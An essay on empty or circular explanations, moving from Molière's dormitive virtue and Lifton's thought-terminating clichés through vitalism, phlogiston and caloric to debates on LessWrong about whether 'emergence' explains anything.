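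The story of Randy could be adapted to test whether labels stop people from asking questions. People would read it with or without the word "Depathapy", then choose between finding out what causes the tendency and going on to another story. If labels stop questions, fewer of those who saw the word should choose to find out the cause. But the opposite result is just as easy to imagine, because people who think a name points to a hidden cause may want to know what that cause is.

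## Dormitive virtues and thought-terminating clichés

Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire*, first performed in Paris on 10 February 1673, includes an oral examination for a medical degree in mock Latin. The examiners ask for the "cause and reason" why opium makes people sleep. The candidate answers that opium has a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to put the senses to sleep. Nobody asks what this virtue is, and a chorus applauds him and declares him worthy of joining the profession.

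"Virtue" here means a power, and "dormitive" means sleep-inducing, so the answer goes round in a small circle:

1. Opium makes people sleep because it has a dormitive virtue.
2. A dormitive virtue is a power to make people sleep.
3. So opium makes people sleep because it has a power to make people sleep.

The examiners already knew that opium makes people sleep, and anything that has an effect has the power to produce it. A *dormitive explanation* attributes an effect to a power defined only as the power to produce that effect. If the candidate had said that opium cools the brain, he would probably have been wrong, but a doctor could have checked whether it did.

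Yudkowsky mentions the scene in *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* and sees the same principle in the vital force. Both answers name something unknown and treat it as an ingredient. But the vital force fits any outcome, whereas a patient who takes opium and stays wide awake would be evidence against its dormitive virtue. The candidate's answer could therefore be false, but it fails as an explanation because the examiners' question already made the same claim.

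### What the answer rules out

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis defends a slightly different version of the answer. A patient takes opium and immediately falls asleep, and the doctor explains that opium has a dormitive virtue. Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and the birth of the driver's grandmother, and nobody could list all of it. The information can be vague, or even negative. If a CIA man was present when "His Excellency" dropped dead, and somebody explains this as a coincidence, we learn that no plot brought the CIA man there.

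Lewis thinks the doctor has given this modest sort of information. He imagines opium merchants who know that the drug is inert but want to sell it as a sleeping aid. Whenever a patient takes opium, they secretly give the patient something that does cause sleep. The doctor has implied that nothing like this happened, and that the sleep has something to do with the properties of the opium itself.

Lewis argues only that the answer rules something out, but predictions also follow from it. Suppose only one patient has ever taken opium. If he fell asleep because he was tired, a well-rested patient who takes the next dose should stay awake. If the opium put him to sleep, she should fall asleep too, even if a locked door keeps the merchants out.

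This is a good defence of Lewis's doctor but a weaker one of Molière's candidate. The doctor has to explain why one person fell asleep on one occasion, when opium is only one of several possible causes. The examiners already accept that opium makes people sleep and want to know why. The candidate tells them only that the cause is *in* the opium rather than, say, in the ceremony of taking it. Lewis doesn't claim that all explanatory information is equally valuable, or that all of it deserves to be called an explanation. A doctor couldn't use the dormitive virtue to work out a dose or to guess whether another plant would work instead. Newton could at least calculate with gravity, which his critics attacked as a similar "occult quality".

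### Explanatory fictions

Some twentieth-century critics thought that the sciences of behaviour were full of dormitive explanations. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), the anthropologist Gregory Bateson describes how they arise. A scientist watches two things interact, such as a man taking opium and falling asleep, and then makes up a cause inside one of them. The scientist usually places the cause in the opium, but could equally place it in the man, as a need for sleep that he "expresses" when he takes the drug. Bateson calls this need "adormitosis".

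One could test whether the cause is in the opium or in the man by giving the opium to other people and giving the man something else. But Bateson is right that it is misleading to choose only one. Opium makes people drowsy because it contains morphine and because their nervous systems have receptors that morphine acts on.

Bateson also jokes that these hypotheses are "dormitive" in another sense, because they put the scientist's "critical faculty" to sleep, and he admits that a critical faculty is another fictitious cause.

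Bateson would not have accepted successful prediction as a defence. He writes that someone who believes in the dormitive principle could spend a lifetime studying it, asking whether it survives heating, which part of a distillate contains it, and what its molecular formula is. Chemists can answer many of these questions, but Bateson expects the answers to lead only to more hypotheses of the same kind.

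Opium is an awkward example for him, because chemists isolated its active ingredient, morphine, early in the nineteenth century, and later researchers could study what it does in the body. Still, the formula for morphine doesn't by itself explain why it causes sleep, and a laboratory could collect facts like this for years without finding out how the drug works.

Bateson has a better example in *Mind and Nature*. A dog in one of Pavlov's laboratories learns to respond differently to two stimuli. The experimenter then makes them more and more alike until no difference is left, and the dog becomes severely disturbed. The usual account is that its "discrimination" has broken down. Bateson objects that he can see a dog discriminate, but not a "discrimination" inside it that might break. He suggests that the dog has learned that it should look for a difference in this situation, and can't stop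 when there is none.

His account predicts things that "broken discrimination" does not. A dog without this training shouldn't be upset by stimuli that give no clue to the right response. Bateson says that such a dog settles down to guessing, and that if one response is right 70% of the time, the dog gives it about 70% of the time. The surroundings should matter too, because the dog uses them to recognize what sort of task it faces. Bateson reports that animals do not develop the symptoms when experimenters take them outside the laboratory and deliver the stimuli and shocks from a distance, through long wires.

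The psychologist B. F. Skinner called such causes "explanatory fictions". His example in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953) is the nest-building instinct. He argues that if "instinct" refers only to the fact that certain birds tend to build nests, it cannot explain why they build them.

A biologist who says that a bird builds its nest by instinct may also mean that it will build one even if it has never seen one. That claim could be false, and if true, it rules out the explanation that young birds learn by watching their elders. In this sense "instinct" is about as informative as the answer from Lewis's doctor. It narrows the search for an explanation, but it doesn't explain how a bird's brain and body produce a nest.

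Skinner made the same complaint about some everyday explanations. He thought that "He eats" and "He is hungry" describe a single set of facts, as do "He smokes a great deal" and "He has the smoking habit". The first pair is unconvincing, since a guest may eat out of politeness and someone fasting may be hungry all day. The second is more convincing if "habit" means only that the man smokes a lot. Skinner thought it dangerous to explain one statement by the other, because we then think we have found the cause and "need search no further".

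Bateson had almost the opposite worry, that scientists keep searching but investigate the properties of something they have only named. The "Depathapy" experiments measured only satisfaction, so they can't show which danger is greater.

### Clichés that end a discussion

In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton describes phrases that stop other people from asking questions. He had interviewed people who went through "thought reform", a programme of confession and re-education that the Chinese Communists used on prisoners and intellectuals. He describes eight features of such environments. One is "loading the language", whose characteristic device is the *thought-terminating cliché*, a short, memorable phrase that compresses a complicated human problem and sounds final.

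His main example is "bourgeois mentality". Suppose a member of a study group says she would like to hear the other side of a political question, and somebody replies that this is her bourgeois mentality. The reply treats her request as a symptom and doesn't address the other side, so the group can now discuss what is wrong with her instead.

The phrase is also a moral judgement. Lifton borrows the expressions "god terms" and "devil terms" from the writer Richard Weaver, for words that stand for ultimate good and ultimate evil. In thought reform, "progressive" and "liberation" were god terms, and "bourgeois" and "imperialist" were devil terms. Anyone who defends the woman therefore seems to be defending something evil. If she protests that her question was reasonable, the others can blame that on her bourgeois upbringing too. Even those who privately agree with her have a reason to repeat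 the phrase, because using the group's language shows that they belong.

Lifton grants that every group has some language of this kind. It was so powerful in thought reform because the authorities controlled what people could read and hear, demanded confessions, and claimed that their doctrine was both sacred and scientific. If a stranger on a bus accused the same woman of having a bourgeois mentality, she could ignore it.

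According to Lifton, loaded language may at first give people a sense of insight and security, which later turns into unease. Some then shout the jargon louder to hide their doubts, while others use the expected phrases in public and look for better ones in private. So a person who repeats a thought-terminating cliché may still be thinking about the question it was meant to settle.

Lifton nevertheless concludes that this language confines everyone exposed to it, including those who don't feel confined. That is more than he could learn from interviews, especially since the Chinese people he interviewed had fled the country and may have disliked the language more than those who stayed. His own book, *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, describes a partial exception. Some European prisoners had to use the word "people" in the official sense, which left out landlords and other "reactionaries",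 but they kept the ordinary meaning for themselves by adopting two pronunciations, "people" and "peepul".

### Telling them apart

| | Dormitive explanation | Semantic stopsign | Thought-terminating cliché |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the term names | An explanation that cites a power defined only by its effect | A word that keeps a particular person from asking the next question | A stock phrase that people use to close a discussion or silence a doubt |
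| Content or use? | Content | Use | Use, though the content is often poor too |
| Whose questions stop? | Possibly nobody's | Those of the person who relies on the word | Mainly other people's, at least in public |
| What would repair it? | Finding out what produces the effect, and how | Asking the next question | Answering the doubt in ordinary words, and letting people raise it safely |

One phrase can have more than one of these faults. Lifton's book reprints the confession of a philosophy professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who was worried about students leaving his department. Of the 28 students in the classes of 1949 to 1951, 14 had moved to other departments and two more were about to. The professor blamed the influence of "idealistic bourgeois pedagogical ideology" and took most of the guilt for it himself. He also blamed bourgeois ideology for his selfishness, and said that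 it showed in his love of abstract concepts, his aloofness from politics and his comfortable life at the university.

If "bourgeois ideology" is only a name for these attitudes and habits, it can't explain why he had them, so this part of the confession is a dormitive explanation. The professor also writes that the department's mission was now to train people to spread Marxism-Leninism, and that some students left because they felt they couldn't study the subjects they needed. The phrase is a thought-terminating cliché as well, because it cuts off the awkward question of whether the new mission had driven some of them away, which he could hardly raise in a confession.

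He is more informative when he admits that he often missed classroom discussions, and that his lectures went round in circles and confused people. A colleague could have asked the students whether they left for those reasons.

We cannot tell from the confession whether "bourgeois ideology" was also a semantic stopsign for the professor. He was writing for people who expected him to accuse himself, so he may have considered the obvious questions and left them out.

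By contrast, an early chemist might say that opium works by a dormitive principle, then heat and distil the opium to find out what that principle is. Her explanation is still dormitive and explains no more than that of Molière's candidate. But the phrase is not a semantic stopsign for her, because she goes on to investigate the principle, and she isn't using the phrase to silence anyone.

### "It's just a stopsign"

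Yudkowsky warned readers not to dismiss whatever they dislike as "just a stopsign", a phrase that can easily become a thought-terminating cliché. It is short and sounds final. Like "bourgeois mentality", it also changes the subject from what somebody said to what is wrong with their thinking. The phrase becomes a semantic stopsign for a critic who uses it without noticing that the other person's claim still needs an answer.

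A fair accusation has to include the question that the person failed to consider. Yudkowsky's *Semantic Stopsigns* gives the example of somebody claiming that Mexican-Americans are plotting to remove all the oxygen from the atmosphere. Most people would ask why they would do that, since they need to breathe too, and whether they even act as a single conspiracy. Yudkowsky says that if you don't ask the same questions when the claim is about corporations, then "corporations" is a stopsign for you. Somebody who hears this accusation knows which questions to think about next, and may have good answers.

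One reader of the essay commented that, from one point of view, all metaphysics is a semantic stopsign. He was sympathetic to the philosopher A. J. Ayer's argument that claims nobody could verify are meaningless. Another reader asked him which obvious next question metaphysics stops people from asking. It is hard to think of one, since metaphysicians routinely ask further questions. If Ayer is right, the problem is the content of their claims, which asking more questions would not fix.

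## Vitalism, phlogiston and caloric

In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, Yudkowsky makes the same charge against the vital force and phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought left things as they burned. Caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, looks like a third case. All three theories were wrong, but a wrong theory can still make useful predictions, so the charge needs checking against how supporters used each one.

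### The vital force

Vitalists attributed the movement and growth of living things to a vital force. In an essay, Yudkowsky illustrates their attitude by quoting the physicist Lord Kelvin. In the older version of the essay, Kelvin seems to say in a single speech that the animal body is not a thermodynamic engine, that our will directs particles inside us, that life is "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on", and that biologists are returning to a vital principle. The only source he gives is a biography.

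Kelvin never made this speech. A later version of the essay splits it into three quotations, from an 1852 paper, an essay in an 1894 volume, and the biography. It also restores the words "most probable", with which Kelvin had hedged his correct claim that the body is not a thermodynamic engine.

Yudkowsky is right about Kelvin's attitude, though he chose a poor text to show it. Some readers have defended Kelvin because the words "hitherto entered on" leave room for future research to succeed. But *The Uniqueness of Life*, a lecture from about 1919, quotes a stronger remark. Kelvin thought that even if chemistry were complete, we would understand the opening of a bud no better than people in his day understood the difference between lead and iron. The comparison has aged badly, since physicists explained that difference within a few decades.

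Kelvin was a vitalist, but he made a claim about living things that an experiment could have disproved. In *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*, he argued that the world is always losing energy that could do mechanical work, and that living matter, even when directed by a creature's will, probably never reverses this loss. He based the claim about living matter on the physics of heat and on known facts about plants and animals, not on a vital force.

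### Wöhler's urea

Yudkowsky and many textbooks say that vitalism suffered a major blow when the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, in a laboratory. Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, calls the usual story a myth and traces how it grew.

In 1828, Wöhler reported that he had tried to make a salt, ammonium cyanate, by combining cyanic acid with ammonia. The white crystals he got did not behave like a salt. They were urea, which chemists had previously obtained only from animals. He wrote excitedly to his former teacher, the Swedish chemist Jakob Berzelius, that he could make urea without a kidney. Both men found it odd that a salt and a non-salt could contain the same elements in the same proportions.

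Wöhler himself questioned whether he had made an organic substance from inorganic ones. Chemists at the time made cyanic acid from animal materials, so a vitalist could say that something organic had survived in the ingredients.

Berzelius replied with congratulations and a joke about bedpans. Nine years later he wrote a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry that described a vital force lying entirely outside the inorganic elements and did not mention urea. The physiologist Johannes Müller accepted that urea had been synthesized but doubted that it was a true organic compound.

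Ramberg finds the first printed version of the legend in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry from the 1840s. Later textbooks copied the version in Hermann Kolbe's 1854 textbook. By 1931, the popular writer Bernard Jaffe was describing how Wöhler made attempt after attempt to refute the vital force until "one afternoon the miracle happened". In 1944, the chemist and historian Douglas McKie protested that people who believe Wöhler drove vitalism out of organic chemistry "will believe anything". Ramberg examined 33 American textbooks from 1922 to 1996 and found that 30 mention Wöhler's urea.

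Ramberg is less dismissive of the legend than McKie was. He thinks Wöhler disliked vitalism and probably had it in mind when he wrote his paper, and that the story may go back to what Wöhler told his friends. But vitalism was a cluster of beliefs that varied from one scientist to the next, and no single experiment could refute them all. In the 1960s the historians Timothy Lipman and John Brooke pointed out that chemists of Wöhler's time distinguished *organic* substances, such as urea, from *organized* bodies, such as a dog. A vitalist could therefore accept that chemists had made urea and still deny that they would ever explain a living body.

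If the synthesis of urea was evidence against the vital force, then the vital force had ruled something out, contrary to Yudkowsky's charge that it fit every possible outcome. A reader of the essay made this objection, and Yudkowsky granted it, answering that every theory of this kind rules out one thing, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation. But if the historians are right, many vitalists' belief did not depend on whether urea could be synthesized. Their belief was then emptier than the textbook story suggests, so Yudkowsky's charge is stronger without his example.

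### Sea urchins and yeast

Other vitalists argued from experiments. In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch shook apart the cells of two-cell sea-urchin embryos. Wilhelm Roux had earlier killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other had grown into half an embryo. Roux's result suggested that an egg is like a machine, with the parts for each side of the body already laid out. If so, Driesch's separated cells should have become half-larvae, but they became whole, smaller larvae.

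Driesch eventually concluded that something outside space directs an embryo's growth, and he called it "entelechy". *The Uniqueness of Life* describes his argument as one of exclusion. He imagined the most intricate machine he could, then raised many facts that it could not account for. No machine he could think of would still work as a whole after being cut in half.

Such an argument is weak because it excludes only the machines one has thought of. Biologists now know that each early cell carries a full set of genes and adjusts its behaviour to its neighbours. They explain Roux's half-embryo by noting that he left the dead cell attached, so the surviving cell still had a neighbour to respond to.

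Entelechy was much vaguer than the experiment that led to it. Driesch supposed that it intervened only at certain steps, by temporarily suspending the conversion of one kind of energy into another. Critics said that this would break the law of conservation of energy. When researchers kept a man in a closed chamber for several days, the energy he gave out seemed to equal the energy he took in. Driesch thought these measurements were not exact enough to settle the matter. He also cited the physicist J. H. Poynting, who had argued that a force that only changes a particle's direction does no work. These replies save entelechy by making its effects too slight to detect. Entelechy also gave no way to predict how many times an experimenter can divide an embryo before the pieces stop developing into larvae.

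Driesch gave up experiments and became a professor of philosophy, but other vitalists kept investigating. The zoologist Richard Assheton disliked entelechy and proposed a physical energy, found only in living matter, that mathematicians could measure in the ordinary way. He tried to show that if cells attract each other, the hollow ball of cells in an early embryo will fold inwards, as it does in the lancelet, a small fish-like animal. Curt Herbst had found that sea-urchin cells separate in seawater without calcium. Biologists now attribute much of the sticking to surface proteins that need calcium to hold. Assheton was wrong about the special energy, but he was asking a good question about what holds cells together.

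Louis Pasteur had made a narrower claim, that sugar ferments into alcohol only as part of the life of yeast cells. In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner reported that he had ground up yeast with sand, pressed out the juice and added sugar. The juice gave off carbon dioxide and produced alcohol, although it contained no living cells. Enzymes in the juice caused the fermentation, and chemists could study them in a flask.

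Buchner clearly refuted the claim about fermentation. Driesch could accept that fermentation was chemical, since his argument was about embryos. Biologists explained one process after another, which left less and less for a vital force to explain, but no single result refuted vitalism as a whole.

### Phlogiston

The German physician Georg Stahl named phlogiston in 1718, after a Greek word for setting on fire, according to Philip Ball. Ball calls the theory arguably the first overarching one in chemistry with a recognisably modern character. It linked two processes that look quite different, the burning of wood to ash in minutes and the rusting of iron over months. Stahl's followers said that the material gives up phlogiston in both cases. The powder left when a metal rusts or is roasted in air was called its *calx*.

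Air was thought to hold only so much phlogiston, so the theory also explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar. Charcoal leaves little ash, so it was taken to be nearly pure phlogiston. Heating a calx with charcoal should therefore put the phlogiston back and restore the metal, and smelters do obtain metal from ore by heating it with charcoal. Chemists still class burning and rusting together, as reactions with oxygen.

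Yudkowsky claims in *Fake Causality* that nobody used phlogiston theory to predict anything. Chemists put a flame in a closed container, watched it go out, and only then said that the air must be full of phlogiston. He thinks they counted the same evidence twice, because they inferred phlogiston from the heat of fire and then felt that phlogiston had predicted the heat.

He compares this to a mistake in counting soldiers in a line, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A soldier in the middle can count the line by asking the man in front how many are ahead and the man behind how many are further back, then adding one for himself. If he instead asks the man behind how many soldiers he can see, the answer may include the soldier who asked, who then counts himself twice. In the same way, we should keep the evidence that led us to a theory separate from the predictions we make with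 it.

This is good advice, but phlogiston is a poor example of ignoring it. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes an experiment that the English chemist Joseph Priestley did in 1783. Priestley then believed that "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, was phlogiston. If so, a calx heated in this gas should absorb it and turn into metal. He put minium, a calx of lead, in a vessel of inflammable air standing over water and heated it with a burning lens. The powder turned into lead, and the water rose in the vessel as the gas disappeared.

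Priestley used phlogiston theory to predict that the powder would change and the gas would disappear, and either prediction could have failed. We now say that the hydrogen combined with oxygen from the calx to form water. Priestley did not notice the new water because he ran the experiment over water. When he repeated it over mercury, the water was easy to see.

The theory's best-known difficulty was that metals become heavier when they turn into calxes, even though they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, writes that the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier learnt of this in 1772 and began to burn phosphorus and sulfur in closed vessels. They gained weight, while the volume of air shrank. Lavoisier came to believe that burning substances take something from the air, later named oxygen, and that phlogiston was unnecessary.

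A few chemists replied that phlogiston has negative weight. Most replied, more sensibly, that a metal loses phlogiston and absorbs something heavier from the air at the same time. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan thought the heavier substance might be "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide, which he believed was a compound of phlogiston and oxygen. He gave up the phlogiston theory in 1791 because he knew of no clear experiment in which fixed air formed that way.

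Henry Cavendish, who had shown that exploding inflammable air with oxygen produces water, proposed a neater version, in which inflammable air is water with added phlogiston and oxygen is water deprived of it. When the two gases combine, the extra phlogiston in one supplies what the other lacks, leaving plain water. Wherever Lavoisier said a metal gains oxygen, Cavendish could say it loses phlogiston and gains water. He admitted in 1784 that it would be hard to decide between the two accounts by experiment.

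Cavendish made this change after the fact, which is Yudkowsky's complaint, but Lavoisier made similar changes. He believed that oxygen makes acids acidic, so burning hydrogen ought to produce an acid. Chang reports that Lavoisier tried to find this acid in 1777 and again in 1781–82, without success. He decided that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen only after Cavendish's result. He also expected chemists to extract oxygen from hydrochloric acid one day, but that acid contains none. If explaining results in hindsight made phlogiston a fake explanation, it would make oxygen one too.

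Historians still disagree about why chemists abandoned phlogiston. Chang lists many respected chemists who rejected Lavoisier's system or accepted only parts of it after 1789. He thinks phlogiston faded because chemists increasingly thought of substances as building blocks with fixed weights. Phlogiston was supposed to be a "principle" that gave metals their shine and fuels their power to burn, and principles did not fit this view.

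Kusch objects that Chang neglects the reasons converts gave, and argues that chemists had good grounds for trusting Lavoisier's work. In 1785, for example, Lavoisier publicly passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron filings. He weighed everything before and after, and concluded that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen. The modern figure is about 0.888, so he was wrong from the second decimal place. But other chemists could check his sums, and many who watched were convinced.

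Chang argues more broadly that chemists lost something useful when they gave up phlogiston. Some had used oxygen to account for weights and kept phlogiston for what we would now treat as questions about energy. Lavoisier handled these questions poorly. He thought the heat of a fire came from oxygen *gas*, so he had trouble explaining gunpowder, which burns without any gas from the air because one of its solid ingredients contains oxygen.

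*Lost in Innovation*, a post on LessWrong, compares phlogiston to electrons, which pass from the fuel to the oxygen when something burns. The comparison is helpful but loose, because the energy released per electron varies greatly between reactions. The number of electrons multiplied by the voltage that drives them would be a closer equivalent. Chang has suggested that chemists should have kept phlogiston for longer. Kusch replies that its supporters never shared a single system to keep. Chang seems right that phlogiston corresponded to something real, but nobody can know whether keeping the word would have helped chemists understand it sooner.

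### Caloric

Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but relied on another invisible substance, caloric, which he listed among the chemical elements in his 1789 textbook. Lewowicz (2009), in *The Purloined Referent*, argues that caloric was the same substance as phlogiston, the "matter of fire", under a new name.

Caloric was supposed to be a weightless fluid whose particles repel one another. According to the theory, a heated object expands because the extra caloric pushes its parts apart, and melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer because the caloric combines with the ice to make water. Caloric could never be created or destroyed, so scientists could calculate how much of it moved between objects. They could correctly predict that a litre of water at 80°C mixed with a litre at 20°C would settle at about 50°C, because the caloric would spread evenly.

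Count Rumford, an American-born physicist who ran the arsenal in Munich, attacked the idea that caloric cannot be created. In 1798 he described using horses to bore a brass cannon with a deliberately blunt tool while the metal sat in a box of water. The water boiled after about two and a half hours. The heat kept coming as long as the horses kept walking, and Rumford argued that no substance stored in the metal could be inexhaustible. He concluded that heat is a kind of motion.

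Supporters of caloric replied that the tool might be squeezing the fluid out of the brass as it cut. Rumford had found that the shavings and solid brass needed the same amount of heat to warm up. This counted against the reply, though the shavings could have lost some caloric and still needed the same amount of heat. Most physicists gave up the caloric theory only after James Joule showed in the 1840s that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat.

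Scientists had begun to doubt the word "caloric" much earlier. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel detected invisible heating rays from the sun and thought of them as rays of caloric. Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised him to write "radiant heat" instead, so that he would not seem to have adopted a French theory he had probably never examined. Herschel happily agreed and said the phrase expressed his meaning extremely well.

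Meanwhile, caloric was helping physicists to solve problems. One was the speed of sound. Isaac Newton had worked out that it should equal the square root of the air's pressure divided by its density. At 0°C and normal pressure, this gives

√(101,325 ÷ 1.293) ≈ 280 metres per second.

The true speed of sound is about 331 metres per second. Newton in effect assumed that air stays at the same temperature as a sound wave passes. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that the wave squeezes the air too quickly for heat to escape. On his view, compression released hidden caloric, which warmed the air. Warmer air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster.

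Laplace showed how to correct for this. It takes about 1.4 times as much heat to warm air by one degree when the air is free to expand as when it is shut in a rigid container. Newton's figure has to be multiplied by the square root of this ratio:

280 × √1.4 ≈ 331 metres per second.

Laplace was explaining a speed of sound that physicists already knew, but he could not adjust the 1.4 to fit it, because other people could measure that number in experiments that didn't involve sound. The first measurements of it were less accurate, and the calculated speed at first matched the known speed less closely.

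The calculation also works without a fluid, since it requires only that air warms up when compressed quickly. Chang still gives caloric some credit, and has argued elsewhere that beliefs about the fluid that physicists later rejected were central to the theory's successes. He is probably right about how Laplace found the answer, but the answer gives us no reason to believe in the fluid now.

Caloric also helped the French engineer Sadi Carnot to found the theory of heat engines in 1824. Lindley (2004), in *Degrees Kelvin*, stresses his insight that an engine goes through a repeating cycle. Carnot pictured caloric falling from a hot boiler to a cold condenser and doing work on the way, as water does when it falls over a mill wheel. He then proved that no engine working between two temperatures can do better than a reversible one, meaning an engine that can also run backwards and use work to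 lift caloric up again:

1. Suppose that some engine gets more work than a reversible engine from the same fall of caloric.
2. Use part of its work to run the reversible engine backwards, which lifts all the caloric back to the boiler.
3. Some work is left over, and everything else is as it was at the start. The pair could go on producing work for ever from nothing.
4. This is impossible, so there is no such engine.

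The second step is wrong, because an engine converts some of its heat into work and delivers less to the condenser than it took from the boiler. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and Kelvin repaired the proof. In Clausius's version, the better engine uses all its work to drive the other one backwards, and the only result is that heat moves from a cold place to a hot one. He took this to be impossible too, so Carnot's conclusion did not depend on caloric.

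In its modern form, the theorem says that a heat engine can turn at most 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature) of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. This is why Kelvin was right about the animal body. Human muscles turn roughly a quarter of the energy they use into work. A heat engine that did this while giving off waste heat at body temperature, about 310 degrees above absolute zero, would need a hot part at 413 degrees (140°C) or more, which is far hotter than any human muscle.

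### Which was a mysterious answer?

The vital force fits the description best, at least in the general form that Kelvin and Berzelius believed in. It had no mechanism, and nobody could use it to calculate anything. Kelvin was also somewhat proud that science couldn't explain it. Entelechy comes close, although an excellent experiment led Driesch to it. Pasteur's claim about fermentation doesn't fit, because Buchner could show that it was false.

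Phlogiston and caloric do not belong in the same group as vital force. Priestley used phlogiston to predict that a red powder would turn into lead, and Laplace used caloric to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound by 51 metres per second. Yudkowsky's essay would have been fairer to chemists if it had called phlogiston a mistake.

Even belief in a vital force did not always stop people from asking questions. Berzelius thought the force lay outside the elements, yet he expected chemists to understand organic compounds by comparing them with inorganic ones. He also encouraged Wöhler, who made urea while trying to do something else.

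## The case against "emergence" as an explanation, and the replies

Yudkowsky admitted that the failures of phlogiston and vitalism are easy to see in hindsight, so he looked for a mysterious answer that people still believed in. He chose "emergence" and attacked it in *The Futility of Emergence*. The essay first appeared on 26 August 2007, according to *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence*, a later discussion thread.

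Yudkowsky's argument, in the version at Read the Sequences, starts from the usual definition of emergent phenomena as large-scale behaviours that arise from the interaction of many small parts. Taken literally, this covers everything bigger than a quark, one of the smallest known particles. A stock-market crash and a quiet day's trading are both emergent. Yudkowsky imagines somebody pointing at the crash and saying, "It's not a quark!" Nobody would accept that as an explanation, and he thinks "It's an emergent phenomenon!" is no better.

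He has no objection to the verb "emerges from". It means the same as "arises from", and both are fine if they introduce a specific model that people can judge on its merits. For example, chemistry arises from interactions between atoms, which physicists can describe with a detailed theory. But if somebody said only that chemistry is an "arising phenomenon", or explained it by "arisence", we would notice that something was missing. "Emergence" may sound better only because we hear it more often, which would fit Hemmatian and Sloman's finding that people prefer explanations with labels in common use.

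One commenter's example from the board game Go shows the proper use of "emerge". Go has no rule that a connected group of stones is safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces. But to capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both spaces at once, and players place one stone at a time. The group's safety therefore emerges from the rules in a way we can see.

Yudkowsky mainly objects to people offering "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" as a complete explanation. He thinks it has all four signs of a mysterious answer, and in particular that people who accept it can't predict anything new about minds. A participant in the later thread had a similar objection when somebody suggested, during an argument, that free will might be an emergent property. He called the suggestion "correct, but unhelpful", since they already knew that everything in the brain results from neurons firing.

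### What the word rules out

Many commenters replied that they had never thought of "emergent" as an explanation and used it to rule other explanations out. A driver in a traffic jam may assume that there has been an accident ahead. If she hears on the radio that the jam is emergent, she learns that it came from the way everyone was driving and not from an accident. Similarly, calling a bee colony emergent means that nobody is in charge of it, although people once believed that the queen was. Some commenters took "life is emergent" to mean that life needs no designer.

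This is modest information, of the same kind that Lewis found in the doctor's answer about opium. How much people learn from it depends on what they already believed. Somebody who thinks the queen gives orders learns something, but two neuroscientists who agree that neurons produce intelligence learn nothing by telling each other that intelligence is emergent.

The word can also correct a bad argument. One commenter imagined telling a philosopher that he was going to use simple logic gates to build a program that understands Chinese. The philosopher objects that no gate understands Chinese, so no collection of gates can. The commenter answers that the understanding will be an emergent property of the whole system, and offers to explain the code. His answer shows that the philosopher's conclusion doesn't follow, but only the code could show that the program understands Chinese, or how. Yudkowsky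 allows this use of the word because a specific model comes with it.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, the 2017 post that compared "emergent" with "recursive", also derives a prediction from the word. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, then individual neurons are not conscious at all. The consciousness of a hive mind with conscious members would not be emergent in this sense. The prediction could be false, so "emergent" does not fit every possible outcome. But most people who call consciousness emergent already believed that neurons are not conscious, and they still can't say which arrangements of neurons are.

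People can easily move from this modest claim to a much bolder one. A comment on *The Reality of Emergence*, another LessWrong post, considers all the possible ways to connect a hundred billion neurons. "Consciousness is an emergent property of neurons" can mean that at least one of these systems is conscious, which is easy to defend because human brains exist. It can also mean that most of them are, so that a big enough random network on a computer is bound to become conscious, but the existence of human brains is no evidence for that.

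### Superconductors and kilograms

Yudkowsky challenged his readers to tell him what emergence *isn't*. One had already asked whether superconductivity, in which a material carries electric current without resistance, was a perfect example of emergence. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that non-superconductivity was emergent too, and "That's the problem." Another commenter replied that the smaller pieces of a non-superconducting material aren't superconducting either, so nothing new appears in the whole.

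Yudkowsky and his critic may have been talking about different things. Someone suggested that Yudkowsky meant ordinary conduction, which also depends on many particles, whereas his critic meant the absence of superconductivity. The critic has the better argument on either reading. The absence of superconductivity isn't emergent, and if ordinary conduction is, the word still isn't empty, just as "metal" is a useful word even though it applies to both copper and iron. Physicists also have more precise reasons, involving phase transitions, for calling superconductivity emergent.

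The critic's answer relies on a common definition, that a property is emergent if the whole has it and the parts do not. This definition covers more than it seems to. In the discussion below the 2017 post, one participant pointed out that a human brain weighs more than a kilogram and none of its neurons does. By this definition, weighing more than a kilogram is as much an emergent property of the brain as being able to appreciate Mozart.

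Another participant tried to exclude such cases by counting only a whole scale, such as weight, as a property. A property would then be emergent only if it made no sense to ask about it for the parts. Neurons have a weight, so weight is not emergent. The first participant replied that people can choose what a scale applies to. If we said that neurons score zero on a scale of consciousness, consciousness would not be emergent. Size might be emergent, because physicists have no single way to define the size of an electron. The other participant then withdrew most of the proposal.

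The definition fits many things that nobody finds mysterious, though Yudkowsky exaggerated when he said that it fits everything above the level of quarks.

### Knowing that something follows, but not how

Other defenders use "emergent" for things that we know follow from lower-level laws, although we can't yet work out how. One gave the example of chemistry, which follows from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Useful calculations from the equation are so hard that chemists mostly work with their own concepts. Someone else replied that we lose nothing if we delete "emergent" and keep the remark about hard calculations. That is true, but we also lose nothing when we spell out any other useful abbreviation.

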